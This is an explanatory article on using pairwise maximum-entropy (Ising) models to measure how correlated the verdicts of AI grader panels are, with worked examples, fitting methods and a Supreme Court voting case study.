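# Measuring correlated agreement among AI graders with pairwise maximum-entropy models

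## What does it mean for several graders to give independent evidence?

An AI grader is a language model that reads a piece of work, such as an exam answer or a database query, and returns a verdict on it. Researchers and developers use graders because human marking is slow and expensive. Many now run several graders on the same item and combine the verdicts. How much a unanimous verdict proves depends on why the graders agreed. Each may have checked the work and judged it correctly, or they may all share a habit from training that leads to the same verdict whether or not it is right. Researchers have begun to use the pairwise maximum-entropy model, known in physics as the Ising model, to describe statistically how the verdicts of a panel of AI graders are correlated.

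### How panels vote

In the simplest setup, a grader receives a question, a criterion and an answer, and ends its output with one of two grades. Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), works this way. According to AISI's *Model Grading* documentation, a user can list several models, each model grades the answer separately, and a grade becomes the final one only when more than half of the models return it.

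In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) proposed replacing a single large model with such panels, because a model tends to favour its own outputs and the largest models are expensive to run. Their panel of three smaller models from three developers matched human judgements more closely than GPT-4 did, at less than a seventh of the price.

The rule for combining votes varies with the job. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark built on German public-law exams, takes the median of three graders' scores because some graders may be systematically harsher than others. Ullah and Serwadda (2026), in *Vibe Coding on Trial*, studied committees that accept a machine-written database query only when every member passes it. They chose unanimity because accepting a wrong query can silently corrupt later work, while a rejected good query only goes to a human.

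### From votes to odds

Suppose an item either deserves to pass ($y=+1$) or deserves to fail ($y=-1$), and grader $i$ returns a vote $s_i$ coded the same way. The votes of $n$ graders are conditionally independent given the true label when

$$P(s_1,\dots,s_n \mid y) = P(s_1\mid y)\,P(s_2\mid y)\cdots P(s_n\mid y).$$

Graders give independent evidence if, once you know the true label, one grader's vote doesn't help you guess another's. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026) note in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* that many classical methods of combining votes, including majority voting, rely on this assumption.

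Under that assumption Bayes' rule takes a convenient form. The odds that the item deserves to pass, once the votes are in, equal the odds beforehand multiplied by one factor per grader:

$$\frac{P(y=+1\mid s_1,\dots,s_n)}{P(y=-1\mid s_1,\dots,s_n)} = \frac{P(y=+1)}{P(y=-1)}\times\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{P(s_i\mid y=+1)}{P(s_i\mid y=-1)}.$$

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so each vote adds its own amount to the log-odds. Independent graders supply separate pieces of evidence in the sense that this amount doesn't depend on how the other graders voted.

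If five graders are each right on 80% of the items that deserve to pass and 80% of those that deserve to fail, one pass vote multiplies the odds that an item deserves to pass by 0.8/0.2 = 4. Five independent pass votes multiply the odds by 4^5 = 1024, so if pass and fail were equally likely beforehand, a unanimous pass is wrong about once in a thousand times. The same ratio of 1024 comes from comparing how often all five graders pass each kind of item, which is with probability 0.8^5, or about 0.328, for an item that deserves to pass and 0.2^5, or 0.00032, for one that deserves to fail.

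A dissenting vote divides the odds by 4, so a split of four to one leaves odds of 64 to 1, the same as three graders who all agree. The general result goes back to Condorcet. As List explains in *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin*, the chance that a majority of independent jurors is right depends on each juror's competence and the margin between the two sides. For a given margin, the number of jurors and the proportion in the majority make no difference. List's more general formula includes the prior probability. If only one item in ten deserves to pass, the odds start at 1 to 9, and five votes to pass bring them to about 114 to 1.

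The two kinds of mistake, passing bad items and failing good ones, also matter separately. Lenient graders that pass 95% of good items and 35% of bad ones are still right 80% of the time when good and bad items are equally common. But each pass vote multiplies the odds that an item is good by only 0.95/0.35, or about 2.7, so a unanimous pass from five of them gives odds of about 147 to 1. Ullah and Serwadda report both the share of correct queries and the share of wrong queries that each committee accepts, because a single accuracy figure changes with the mix of items.

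### Condorcet's theorem

Condorcet also supplied the usual argument for large panels. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states his 1785 result in modern form. The result assumes that voters are right or wrong independently of one another, and that each has the same probability of being right, greater than one half. The probability that the majority is right then rises with the size of the group (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty as the group grows. If each voter is right 80% of the time, the majority is right 89.6% of the time in a group of three, 94.2% in a group of five and 98.0% in a group of nine. If each voter is right less than half the time, larger groups do worse.

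*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) traces the appeal of AI panels to this theorem. The reasoning is that models from different providers, trained on different data, should make different mistakes, which a majority vote should cancel out. But the theorem also implies that a big enough crowd is infallible. Because that is implausible, the Stanford entry suggests treating the conclusion as an argument against the theorem's premises. The weak premise is usually independence.

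### Agreement, correlated votes and correlated errors

People who call two graders "correlated" may mean any of three quantities. The agreement rate is the share of items on which the two graders return the same vote. The vote correlation is the ordinary correlation coefficient between their votes, which discounts the agreement that arises because both graders pass most items. (Verga and colleagues preferred Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance, to plain percentages for a similar reason.) The error correlation is the same coefficient computed on their mistakes, coded as 1 where a grader's vote differs from the true label and 0 where it matches. It requires true labels or a stand-in for them, such as the majority answer of 100 human annotators per item, which Kohli used.

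The three can come apart completely. The table works them out for four imaginary pairs of graders, with good and bad items equally common.

| Pair of graders | Agreement rate | Vote correlation | Error correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each right on 95% of items, mistakes unrelated | 90.5% | 0.81 | 0 |
| Each passes a random 95% of items, good or bad | 90.5% | 0 | 0.81 |
| Each right on 80% of items, mistakes unrelated | 68% | 0.36 | 0 |
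| One right on 80% of items, the other copies it | 100% | 1 | 1 |

The accurate pair in the top row and the pair that passes nearly everything agree equally often. The accurate graders' votes are correlated because both follow the truth. The indiscriminate graders' votes are uncorrelated, but their errors fall on the same items because both pass almost every bad one. The indiscriminate pair also satisfies conditional independence, since among bad items, knowing one vote does not help predict the other. A positive error correlation therefore does not by itself show that conditional independence has failed, and checking for that requires looking at good and bad items separately.

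Accurate graders, for their part, cannot avoid correlated votes. Let $d_i$ be the difference between the rate at which grader $i$ passes good items and the rate at which it passes bad ones, and let $\pi$ be the share of items that are good. If two graders are conditionally independent, the covariance of their votes is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(s_i,s_j)=4\pi(1-\pi)\,d_i\,d_j.$$

This is zero only when one of the graders cannot tell good from bad or when every item is of the same kind. For two graders that are each right 80% of the time on a balanced set, $d$ is 0.6 and the correlation is 0.36. Once the first grader has passed an item, the chance that the second passes it rises from 50% to 68%. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, credits Richard Jeffrey with the general point that two sources that are even slightly reliable, and independent given the truth, cannot be independent in the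 plain sense. A positive vote correlation is therefore to be expected from good graders and is no sign of a fault.

### Graders that never communicate

The AISI documentation and *GPBam* both describe their graders as working "independently", meaning that each model does its own grading. This is causal independence, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a tempting mistake to infer probabilistic independence from it. A secret ballot stops voters from influencing each other, but the same things can still influence all of them. For example, they may have heard the same witness, learned the same concepts and methods, or sat in the same hot room.

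AI graders have many common causes, among which Balasubramanian and colleagues list training data, architectures, prompts and failure modes. The grading set-up can add more. In *GPBam*, every grader receives the same reference solution along with the machine-written essay, so an error in that solution could mislead all three. Repeated votes from one model are the clearest case of common causes, and *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that enlarging such juries barely changed their accuracy.

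Even a rare common cause can greatly weaken the evidence from a unanimous pass. The five graders in the earlier example are each right 80% of the time. If a polished style makes all five pass one item in a hundred, whether it is good or bad, and they behave as before on the other 99, each grader's own accuracy hardly changes. But the probability that all five pass a bad item rises from 0.00032 to 0.0103, and the odds behind a unanimous pass fall from 1024:1 to about 32:1.

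One could try to restore independence by holding the style fixed along with the true label. The votes would then be conditionally independent within each group of items, polished or plain. According to the Stanford entry, holding more common causes fixed makes independence more believable, but some of the resulting groups consist of misleading cases, in which voters are usually wrong. The five graders are always wrong about bad items with a polished style, and adding a sixth like them would only make the panel look more certain. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, had already used networks of causes to challenge Condorcet's assumption for jurors who all rely on one body of evidence. The loss of independent evidence appears to be large for AI graders. By one measure, Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*,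 found that a panel of 32 was equivalent to only about two independent votes.

### What a second witness adds

Goldman's paper is about a layperson who must choose between rival experts and wonders whether to side with the view that more of them hold. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. The followers are exactly as reliable as the guru because they hold the same opinions, but a layperson who has already heard from the guru should not change their view after hearing from the followers.

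His proof uses Bayes' rule without assuming independence. In terms of graders, the evidence in two pass votes splits into two factors:

$$\frac{P(s_1=+1\mid y=+1)}{P(s_1=+1\mid y=-1)}\times\frac{P(s_2=+1\mid s_1=+1,\;y=+1)}{P(s_2=+1\mid s_1=+1,\;y=-1)}.$$

The left-hand factor measures the evidence from the first vote alone. The right-hand factor compares how often the second grader agrees with the first when the first is right and when it is wrong. A blind follower always agrees, so both probabilities are 1 and the factor is 1. A follower who agrees 80% of the time, or 40%, also adds no evidence if the percentage is the same whether the first grader is right or wrong. Goldman calls such a follower a "non-discriminating reflector".

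The second vote adds evidence exactly when the right-hand factor exceeds 1, which doesn't require full conditional independence. Suppose the first grader's pass is worth a factor of 4, and the second grader passes 90% of the items the first passed correctly and 60% of those it passed wrongly. The second pass is then worth a factor of 1.5, and the two together are worth 6, compared with 4 if the second grader merely copied the first and 16 if the two passes were independent and worth 4 each. Dependence can even make the pair stronger than two independent graders. If the second grader passes 80% of the first one's correct passes but only 5% of its wrong ones, its pass is worth a factor of 16 and the pair is worth 64.

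Goldman describes two routes by which a second expert can meet the condition. The second expert may reach the belief without going through the first, as when two people witness an event from different places or run separate experiments. Alternatively, the second may hear the first one's reasons, look for objections that the first never considered, and concur only after answering them. Either way, the second expert could have caught an error that the first missed. A small group of reliable and largely independent experts can therefore provide stronger evidence than a bigger group that takes its views from a few leaders.

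Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, agrees that siding with the larger number of experts is often a bad idea, but denies that a dependent opinion is always worthless and argues that Goldman's formal argument needs an illegitimate assumption. The principle looks vulnerable when followers choose whom to follow, because if they tend to pick leaders with good records, a large following is some evidence that the leader is reliable. This objection has less force for graders that share a habit because they trained on the same text, since nobody selected the habit for its accuracy.

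Zach Barnett, another philosopher, ties dependence to prediction. If one could have predicted with certainty that two thinkers would reach the same conclusion, their shared belief is no stronger evidence than one of their beliefs alone. This rule applies both to copies of a grader and to infallible graders, because two infallible graders are certain to agree and the second adds no evidence.

A table of votes from a panel of AI graders does not contain the right-hand factor in Goldman's argument. It shows how often the second grader passes what the first passes across all items, but the condition requires separate rates for good and bad items. *JuryProbe* (2026) raises the practical version of this problem by asking when agreement among graders that check facts without a reference answer should stop counting as reliable evidence. The problem can be split into two exact questions. What can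 one learn about the source of the agreement from a table of votes alone? How much more can one learn if some of the items also have true labels?

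## What is a pairwise maximum-entropy model, and how is it fitted to votes?

A panel's votes form a table with one row per item and one column per grader, where each cell is +1 for a pass or −1 for a fail. With $n$ graders, a row can have any of $2^n$ patterns, and a complete description of how the panel votes would give the probability of each. A pairwise maximum-entropy model uses far fewer numbers, one for each grader and one for each pair of graders.

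### Deriving the model from averages

Fitting the model requires two sets of averages. The mean vote $m_i$ is the share of items that grader $i$ passes minus the share it fails. The pair average $q_{ij}$ is the average of the product $s_is_j$. This product is +1 when graders $i$ and $j$ agree and −1 when they disagree, so $q_{ij}$ equals the share of items they agree on minus the share they disagree on. If both mean votes are zero, $q_{ij}$ is the correlation between the two graders' votes.

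With three or more graders, these averages usually don't determine the pattern probabilities, because infinitely many distributions share the same averages. In 1957, the physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed choosing the one with the largest entropy. *Statistical mechanics of the US Supreme Court* (Lee, Broedersz and Bialek, 2017) uses this rule to derive a model of judges' votes, and the same derivation works for graders.

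Entropy measures how unpredictable the patterns are. Claude Shannon defined it in 1948 as

$$S=-\sum_{s}P(s)\ln P(s),$$

where the sum runs over all $2^n$ patterns. It is zero if the panel always produces the same pattern and largest if all patterns are equally likely. Measured in bits (with logarithms to base 2), the entropy of three graders that toss fair coins is 3. Shannon proved that no other measure of randomness satisfies a few simple requirements. Maximising entropy therefore gives the most random votes that still have the observed averages, and adds no structure that the averages don't demand.

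Nguyen, Zecchina and Berg (2017), in *Inverse statistical problems*, recount another argument for the rule, which they credit to Wallis. Suppose we fill in many very long vote tables by throwing a fair die for each row, with one face for each pattern. If we keep only the tables whose averages match the observed ones, the most likely pattern frequencies in those tables are those of the maximum-entropy distribution.

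To find this distribution, add to the entropy one term for each condition that the probabilities must meet, multiplied by an unknown number (a Lagrange multiplier):

$$-\sum_{s}P(s)\ln P(s)+\sum_i h_i\Big(\sum_s P(s)s_i-m_i\Big)+\sum_{i<j}J_{ij}\Big(\sum_s P(s)s_is_j-q_{ij}\Big)+\lambda\Big(\sum_s P(s)-1\Big).$$

The terms with $h_i$ enforce the mean votes, the terms with $J_{ij}$ enforce the pair averages, and the term with $\lambda$ makes the probabilities add up to one. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each $P(s)$ is zero:

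$$-\ln P(s)-1+\sum_i h_is_i+\sum_{i<j}J_{ij}s_is_j+\lambda=0.$$

Solving for $P(s)$ gives the model:

$$P(s)=\frac{1}{Z}\exp\Big(\sum_i h_is_i+\sum_{i<j}J_{ij}s_is_j\Big).$$

Here $Z$ is the sum of the exponentials over all patterns. The multipliers that enforce the averages are the model's parameters. Each $h_i$ is called a field and each $J_{ij}$ a coupling.

Both names come from physics. In the Ising model of a magnet, each atom points up or down, a magnetic field favours one direction, and a positive coupling makes two atoms tend to point the same way. Statisticians use the same formula to analyse contingency tables. *Network Psychometrics* (2016) identifies it as the log-linear model with only pairwise associations.

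The saving in parameters grows quickly with the size of the panel:

| Graders | Vote patterns | Free probabilities | Fields | Couplings | Parameters in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| 9 | 512 | 511 | 9 | 36 | 45 |

The model uses only pair averages, though Nguyen and colleagues concede that there is no reason in principle to ignore the rest of the data. A practical reason is that the averages of triple products are hard to estimate from a modest number of items, and a panel of nine graders has 84 triples. Real votes may be less random than their pair averages allow, so a fitted model still has to pass a test, such as predicting how often three graders fail an item together.

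### What fields and couplings mean

The easiest way to read the parameters is to fix every vote except one. All the terms that don't involve grader $i$ then cancel, which leaves

$$\ln\frac{P(s_i=+1\mid\text{other votes})}{P(s_i=-1\mid\text{other votes})}=2h_i+2\sum_{j\neq i}J_{ij}s_j.$$

If grader $j$'s vote changes from fail to pass while the others stay fixed, the odds that grader $i$ passes the item are multiplied by $e^{4J_{ij}}$. A positive coupling raises those odds and a negative one lowers them. If the coupling is zero, grader $j$'s vote doesn't help predict grader $i$'s vote once the other graders' votes are known.

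The field is a grader's own lean towards pass or fail, which can differ from its mean vote. In a panel of two with $h_1=0$, $h_2=0.5$ and $J_{12}=0.5$, grader 1 has no lean of its own, but it passes about 61% of items because its votes tend to match those of grader 2, which leans towards pass. A grader's field alone determines its mean vote, through $m_i=\tanh h_i$, only when all its couplings are zero.

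### Three graders, three correlations

A three-grader example that can be solved by hand shows how far couplings and correlations can differ. Each grader passes half of the items, so all mean votes are zero. The vote correlation is 0.6 between graders 1 and 2 and between graders 2 and 3, and 0.3 between graders 1 and 3.

Let $p_0$ be the probability that all three agree and $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$ the probabilities that grader 1, 2 or 3 dissents alone. Graders 1 and 2 agree when the panel is unanimous or grader 3 is the dissenter, so $p_0+p_3-p_1-p_2=0.6$. The other two pairs give similar equations, and the four probabilities add up to one. The solution is:

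| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| All three agree | 0.625 |
| Grader 1 dissents | 0.175 |
| Grader 2 dissents | 0.025 |
| Grader 3 dissents | 0.175 |

The averages don't determine how each outcome's probability is split between its two versions, such as three passes and three fails. That split depends on the average of $s_1s_2s_3$, which could lie anywhere from −0.1 to 0.1. Entropy is highest, at 2.44 bits, when this average is zero and both versions of every outcome are equally likely, and it falls to 2.41 bits at either end of the range.

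All the fields are then zero, and the couplings follow from ratios of the probabilities:

$$J_{12}=\tfrac14\ln\frac{p_0\,p_3}{p_1\,p_2}=\tfrac14\ln 25\approx0.805,\qquad J_{13}=\tfrac14\ln\frac{p_0\,p_2}{p_1\,p_3}\approx-0.168.$$

The coupling $J_{23}$ is also 0.805. So all three correlations are positive, yet one of the couplings is negative.

The negative coupling between graders 1 and 3 means that, among items grader 2 passes, grader 1 is more likely to pass an item when grader 3 fails it (87.5%) than when grader 3 passes it (78.1%). Graders 1 and 3 still agree fairly often overall because both tend to agree with grader 2. If that were the whole explanation, their correlation would be 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and their coupling would be zero. The actual correlation of 0.3 is lower, so the coupling is negative.

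The coupling of −0.168 between graders 1 and 3 does not show that they check the work independently. Independent checking concerns how their votes are related once the true label is fixed, whereas the coupling describes how they are related once grader 2's vote is fixed. The same vote table and coupling can therefore occur with different error correlations. If grader 2 is always right, graders 1 and 3 are each right on 80% of items, and their error correlation is about −0.09. If the true labels are instead coin tosses unrelated to anyone's vote, all three graders are right half the time, and the error correlation between graders 1 and 3 is 0.3.

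The negative coupling is evidence that the panel as a whole is not checking independently. If all three graders were conditionally independent given the true label, the correlation $\rho_{ij}$ between the votes of graders $i$ and $j$ would equal $r_ir_j$, where $r_i$ is the correlation between grader $i$'s votes and the label. The ratio $\rho_{12}\rho_{23}/\rho_{13}$ would then equal $r_2^2$, which cannot exceed 1. Here the ratio is 0.36/0.3 = 1.2, so no two-valued label could make these three graders conditionally independent.

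A coupling also depends on which other graders are on the panel. Without grader 2, the coupling between graders 1 and 3 would be +0.310, even though their votes would not change. Couplings from panels with different members are therefore not directly comparable.

Scientists in other fields use couplings because correlations pass along chains in this way. For example, positions that touch in a folded protein tend to change together across species, so biologists look for pairs that do. Nguyen and colleagues show a bacterial protein in which only about half of the 20 most correlated pairs are close together in the folded structure. The most strongly coupled pairs include far fewer false contacts. In *Statistical mechanics for Scrabble predicts strategy, entropy and language*, Witteveen and Bauer (2026) found that tiles on neighbouring squares of finished boards have positive correlations in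 every direction, while the couplings between diagonal neighbours are negative. They attribute this to the rule that a word laid alongside another must also form valid words crosswise.

The couplings could be checked against X-ray images in the protein case and against the rules in the game case. For AI graders, the nearest equivalent is a set of true labels.

### Fitting the model

For a small panel the direct method is also the best one. Start with every field and coupling at zero. List all $2^n$ patterns, calculate their probabilities from the formula, and work out the model's mean votes and pair averages. Then move each parameter by a fraction $\eta$ of the gap between the data and the model:

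$$h_i\leftarrow h_i+\eta\,(m_i^{\text{data}}-m_i^{\text{model}}),\qquad J_{ij}\leftarrow J_{ij}+\eta\,(q_{ij}^{\text{data}}-q_{ij}^{\text{model}}).$$

The procedure repeats until the gaps between the model's averages and the observed averages vanish. These gaps are also the slopes of the log-likelihood (the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the observed votes, averaged over items), so matching the averages gives the same parameters as maximum likelihood. Nguyen and colleagues prove that the log-likelihood has a single peak, so the starting point doesn't affect the answer.

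In the three-grader example with $\eta=0.5$, the first step sets $J_{12}$ and $J_{23}$ to 0.3 and $J_{13}$ to 0.15. The second step raises $J_{13}$ to 0.18, but the model's correlation between graders 1 and 3 is then 0.34, above its target of 0.3, because part of that correlation comes through grader 2. From then on $J_{13}$ falls, settling at −0.168.

This method needs a list of all possible vote patterns, which doubles in length with each extra grader. *Network Psychometrics* describes full maximum likelihood as possible only for fewer than about ten variables. Nguyen and colleagues ran it on 20, which have about a million patterns, so that limit is cautious. The panel of 32 graders that Li and colleagues studied has 4.3 billion patterns. For large panels, one can estimate the model's averages from simulated votes instead of a complete list, but every step of the fitting then needs a new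 simulation.

Pseudo-likelihood, which the statistician Julian Besag developed in the 1970s, avoids the list. It uses the formula for one grader's vote given all the others, which is a logistic regression. The method regresses each grader's votes on the votes of the rest of the panel. With votes coded ±1, the intercept in grader $i$'s regression is $2h_i$ and the coefficient on grader $j$'s vote is $2J_{ij}$. Each pair gets two estimates, one from each grader's regression, and these are usually averaged.

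With unlimited data, pseudo-likelihood and full likelihood give the same answer. In tests on 15,000 simulated samples of 64 variables, Nguyen and colleagues found that pseudo-likelihood recovered the true couplings better than the other approximations they tried. For smaller systems, it did as well as the exact method.

Grader panels, however, often have only a few hundred items. *Likelihood Based Inference in Fully and Partially Observed Exponential Family Graphical Models* (2024) reports simulations closer to this size, with three or five variables and 100 samples. Bootstrap confidence intervals from full likelihood were shorter than those from pseudo-likelihood and contained the true couplings more often. A panel of three to nine graders has at most 512 possible vote patterns, so there is little reason to approximate the likelihood. Pseudo-likelihood is the better choice for panels of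 several dozen graders, if there are many items. Witteveen and Bauer used it to model the 225 squares of a Scrabble board with data from about 50,000 games.

Mean-field inversion is the quickest method. It needs only the matrix $C$ of covariances between votes and estimates each coupling from the inverse of that matrix:

$$J_{ij}\approx-(C^{-1})_{ij}.$$

For the three graders this gives 1.034, 1.034 and −0.148, compared with the exact values of 0.805, 0.805 and −0.168. The signs are right, but the two strong couplings are nearly 30% too large. Nguyen and colleagues saw the same overestimate of large couplings in their tests, and found that more data does not fix the errors of mean-field methods when couplings are strong. In *Learning and Testing Inverse Statistical Problems For Interacting Systems Undergoing Phase Transition* (Bae, Bocchi and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on these methods,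 pseudo-likelihood performed as well as mean-field inversion or better at every temperature tested. Mean-field inversion is still useful for a first look at a large panel or as a starting point for a slower method, but it is a poor choice for a panel that contains several copies of one model, because near-identical columns of votes make the covariance matrix almost impossible to invert reliably.

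### Coding votes as 0 and 1

Many programs code the two verdicts as 0 and 1 rather than −1 and +1. Haslbeck, Epskamp and colleagues (2018), in *Interpreting the Ising Model*, give the exact conversion. With asterisks for the parameters in 0/1 coding,

$$J^*_{ij}=4J_{ij},\qquad h^*_i=2h_i-2\sum_{j\neq i}J_{ij}.$$

In the example, the couplings become 3.219, 3.219 and −0.673. The fields, which were all zero, become −1.273, −3.219 and −1.273, even though no probability has changed. A reader who mistook these fields for the graders' own leanings would think all three were strict.

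The fields change because they have a different meaning in each coding. In ±1 coding, $2h_i$ is the log-odds that grader $i$ passes an item, averaged over all combinations of the other votes with equal weight. In 0/1 coding, $h^*_i$ is the log-odds that grader $i$ passes an item when every other grader fails it. Grader 2 almost never passes an item that both of the others fail, so $h^*_2$ is strongly negative.

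Since the two versions fit any data equally well, Haslbeck and colleagues say the choice has to depend on what the labels mean. They suggest −1 and +1 for opposed positions, such as disagreeing and agreeing, and 0 and 1 for the absence or presence of something. Pass and fail look like opposed positions, though 0/1 coding might suit graders that only flag faults.

The choice of coding also changes the effect of stronger couplings. Haslbeck and colleagues simulated ten variables with all fields at zero and raised every coupling. In ±1 coding, the average number of positive values stayed at five, but all ten variables took the same value more often. In 0/1 coding, the average number of 1s rose.

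A paper should therefore state its coding and report its fields along with its couplings. The couplings also depend on how the sum is written. Witteveen and Bauer count each pair twice, so two of their couplings add up to one $J_{ij}$ in the formula above. Some algorithms also depend on the coding. *Energy landscape analysis of neuroimaging data* (2016) warns that iterative scaling, another way of matching the averages, generally fails with ±1 votes. It takes the logarithm of the ratio between an observed and a modelled average, and the two may have opposite signs.

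### Treating pass and fail as interchangeable

Lee and colleagues simplified their main model by adding to the data a copy of every observed voting pattern with all the votes reversed. This makes every mean vote zero and removes the fields. They could justify this because what counts as a "yes" depends on how the lower court ruled. When they instead labelled votes as conservative or liberal and included fields, the couplings hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.98 between the two sets.

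For graders, pass and fail are not arbitrary labels, and symmetrising can produce a coupling where none exists. In the earlier example, two graders each pass a random 95% of items. A model with fields describes their votes correctly, with $h=1.47$ for each grader and a coupling of zero. But they agree on 90.5% of items, so their pair average after symmetrising is 0.81, and a model without fields can fit this only with a coupling of 1.13. Because this would make a lenient panel look tightly coupled, the fields should stay in unless a panel passes and fails items about equally often.

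### Rare dissent and regularisation

Good graders seldom disagree, which makes their couplings hard to estimate. With two graders, the coupling depends on how many items fall in each cell of a two-by-two table:

$$J_{12}=\tfrac14\ln\frac{N_{\text{both pass}}\;N_{\text{both fail}}}{N_{\text{only 1 passes}}\;N_{\text{only 2 passes}}}.$$

Suppose that among 200 items both graders pass 170, both fail 20, and only grader 2 passes the other 10. The estimated coupling is infinite because there is no item that only grader 1 passes. If one of the 170 had been such an item, the estimate would be 1.46, and with two it would be 1.28. In a larger panel, the same problem occurs if any one pair of graders has a combination of votes that never appears in the data. Similarly, Nguyen and colleagues note that in the Ising model generally, a variable that takes only one value has an infinite field. This would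 apply to a grader that passed every item in the data.

The standard remedy is regularisation, which subtracts a penalty for large parameters from the log-likelihood before maximising it. An $\ell_2$ penalty, proportional to the sum of the squared couplings, shrinks them all and keeps them finite. An $\ell_1$ penalty, proportional to the sum of their absolute values, also sets many of them exactly to zero. One can choose the penalty's strength by holding back some items from the fit and checking which strength best predicts the votes on them.

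An $\ell_1$ penalty works well when most pairs have no coupling. Bae and colleagues point to evidence that, with careful tuning, it can also handle densely connected systems. However, *Sparse estimation in Ising Model via penalized Monte Carlo methods* (2016) reports that a popular method based on $\ell_1$-penalised logistic regression failed completely when a small group of variables was densely coupled, though it did well on a sparser network. AI graders that share training data may well resemble the dense group, so an $\ell_2$ penalty is the safer default.

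Either penalty moves couplings towards zero, the value they would have if the graders' votes were unrelated. A heavily penalised fit therefore tends to understate how closely the votes are related, which is a problem for anyone worried about shared error. Small couplings are hard to interpret unless the strength of the penalty is also reported.

### How many items are enough?

Analysts usually estimate the error in a coupling with the bootstrap. They draw items from the data at random, with replacement, until the new set is as large as the original, and then refit the model. They repeat this several hundred times and measure how much each coupling varies. If the data include several answers to the same question, it is better to draw whole questions, because those answers are not independent evidence.

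Lee and colleagues had 895 votes from nine judges. The standard error of each correlation was below 0.034, but the standard errors of the couplings ranged from 0.07 to 0.2. The strongest couplings, about two-thirds of the total, kept the same sign in at least 95% of the bootstrap samples, but the signs of the weakest were uncertain.

*Network Psychometrics* cites a rule of thumb from log-linear analysis that there should be three times as many observations as parameters, which means 135 items for nine graders. If errors shrink with the square root of the number of items, 135 items of data like those from the court would give couplings with standard errors of roughly 0.2 to 0.5. Those errors are too large to answer most questions about which graders are coupled.

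The three-grader example shows where the difficulty lies. With the fields fixed at zero and $M$ items, the standard error of each coupling is approximately

$$\frac{1}{4\sqrt{M}}\sqrt{\frac1{p_0}+\frac1{p_1}+\frac1{p_2}+\frac1{p_3}}\approx\frac{1.82}{\sqrt M}.$$

At 100 items this standard error is 0.18, larger in magnitude than the coupling of −0.168. With about 470 items, the coupling would be two standard errors from zero. Three-quarters of the sum under the root comes from $1/p_2$, the term for the rarest outcome, in which grader 2 dissents alone. This happens on only two or three items in every hundred, so the estimates depend heavily on those few items.

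Nguyen and colleagues describe a theorem by Santhanam and Wainwright on the minimum number of samples any method needs to work out which couplings are zero. For weak couplings, this minimum grows with the inverse square of the smallest nonzero coupling. With nine graders, any method needs at least 110 items if that coupling is 0.1, and at least 440 if it is 0.05.

Strong couplings are hard to measure too. In *Spatially Resolved Reconstruction of Ising Couplings in Tunable Colloidal Artificial Spin Lattices*, Qu, Zhang and Ma (2026) simulated a lattice of 331 particles and needed more than 10,000 samples to bring the relative error below 0.1. When the average coupling was 1 or more in size, the error stayed above 0.2. Panels of graders are much smaller, so these figures don't carry over directly, but the paper's check for too little data does. Too little data makes fitted couplings look more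 varied than they are, so one can fit the model to a growing share of the data and see whether the standard deviation of the couplings levels off. In recordings of real particles, it fell from about 0.2 with the shortest recording and levelled off near 0.06. If it is still falling when all the data are used, there are too few items.

The probabilities of common vote patterns are easier to estimate than individual couplings. If the errors in the court model's 36 couplings were independent, the error in a pattern's log probability would be about six times the error in one coupling. Lee and colleagues found that the error in log probability was only 0.2 to 0.3 for common patterns, because the coupling errors largely offset one another. A few hundred items may therefore be enough to estimate how often a whole panel agrees, even if the sign of a particular coupling remains in doubt.

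## What did the model find in court votes, and do couplings mean influence?

Like a panel of graders, the nine justices of the US Supreme Court each vote yes or no on the same cases. Lee and colleagues fitted the pairwise model to 895 votes of the second Rehnquist Court, whose membership did not change from 1994 to 2005. Their main model, which treats yes and no as interchangeable, has 36 couplings and no fields.

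All 36 correlations were positive. Even Clarence Thomas and John Paul Stevens, at the conservative and liberal ends of the court, agreed slightly more often than they disagreed. The chance of a yes from Stevens was 50% overall and about 54% when Thomas voted yes. The couplings, however, were a mix of positive and negative, as in the three-grader example. The coupling between Stevens and the conservative Antonin Scalia was about −0.36. If Scalia's vote changes from no to yes in the model while the other seven votes stay fixed, the odds that Stevens votes yes fall to about a quarter of what they were.

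The signs of the couplings did not follow the justices' politics exactly. Stevens's coupling with Thomas was about +0.1, even though Thomas and Scalia had very similar voting records. Lee and colleagues found this surprising, but the sign of such a weak coupling is uncertain.

### How well pairs predicted whole votes

The fit uses only the correlations between pairs of justices, so the frequency of unanimous votes is a prediction. It is the sum of the model's probabilities for the two unanimous patterns (nine yes votes or nine no votes). The predicted frequency of 5–4 splits is the same kind of sum over the 252 patterns with that split. The model predicts about twice as many unanimous votes as 5–4 splits, which matches the court's record, and its probabilities for majorities of every size are accurate to within about 10%. Nine independent justices who each voted yes half the time would be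 unanimous in 0.4% of cases and split 5–4 in 49%.

The model also picks out the court's typical divisions, although Lee and colleagues gave it no information about the justices' politics. A voting pattern is a peak if changing any single vote produces a less probable pattern. The fitted model has three peaks: unanimity, a 5–4 split between conservatives and liberals, and a 7–2 vote with Scalia and Thomas dissenting. Each has a mirror image in which all the votes are reversed.

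To measure how much of the court's correlation the pairs account for, they compared three entropies:

$$F=\frac{S_1-S_2}{S_1-S}.$$

Here $S_1$ is the entropy if the justices voted independently, $S_2$ is the entropy of the pairwise model, and $S$ is the entropy of the real votes. The denominator is the total correlation, which measures how much more predictable the real votes are than independent ones, and the numerator is the part the pairwise model captures. When yes and no are interchangeable, $S_1$ is exactly 9 bits. The real entropy was around 5 bits, which leaves about 4 bits of correlation. A pairwise model that captured 95% of that would have an entropy of about 5.2 bits.

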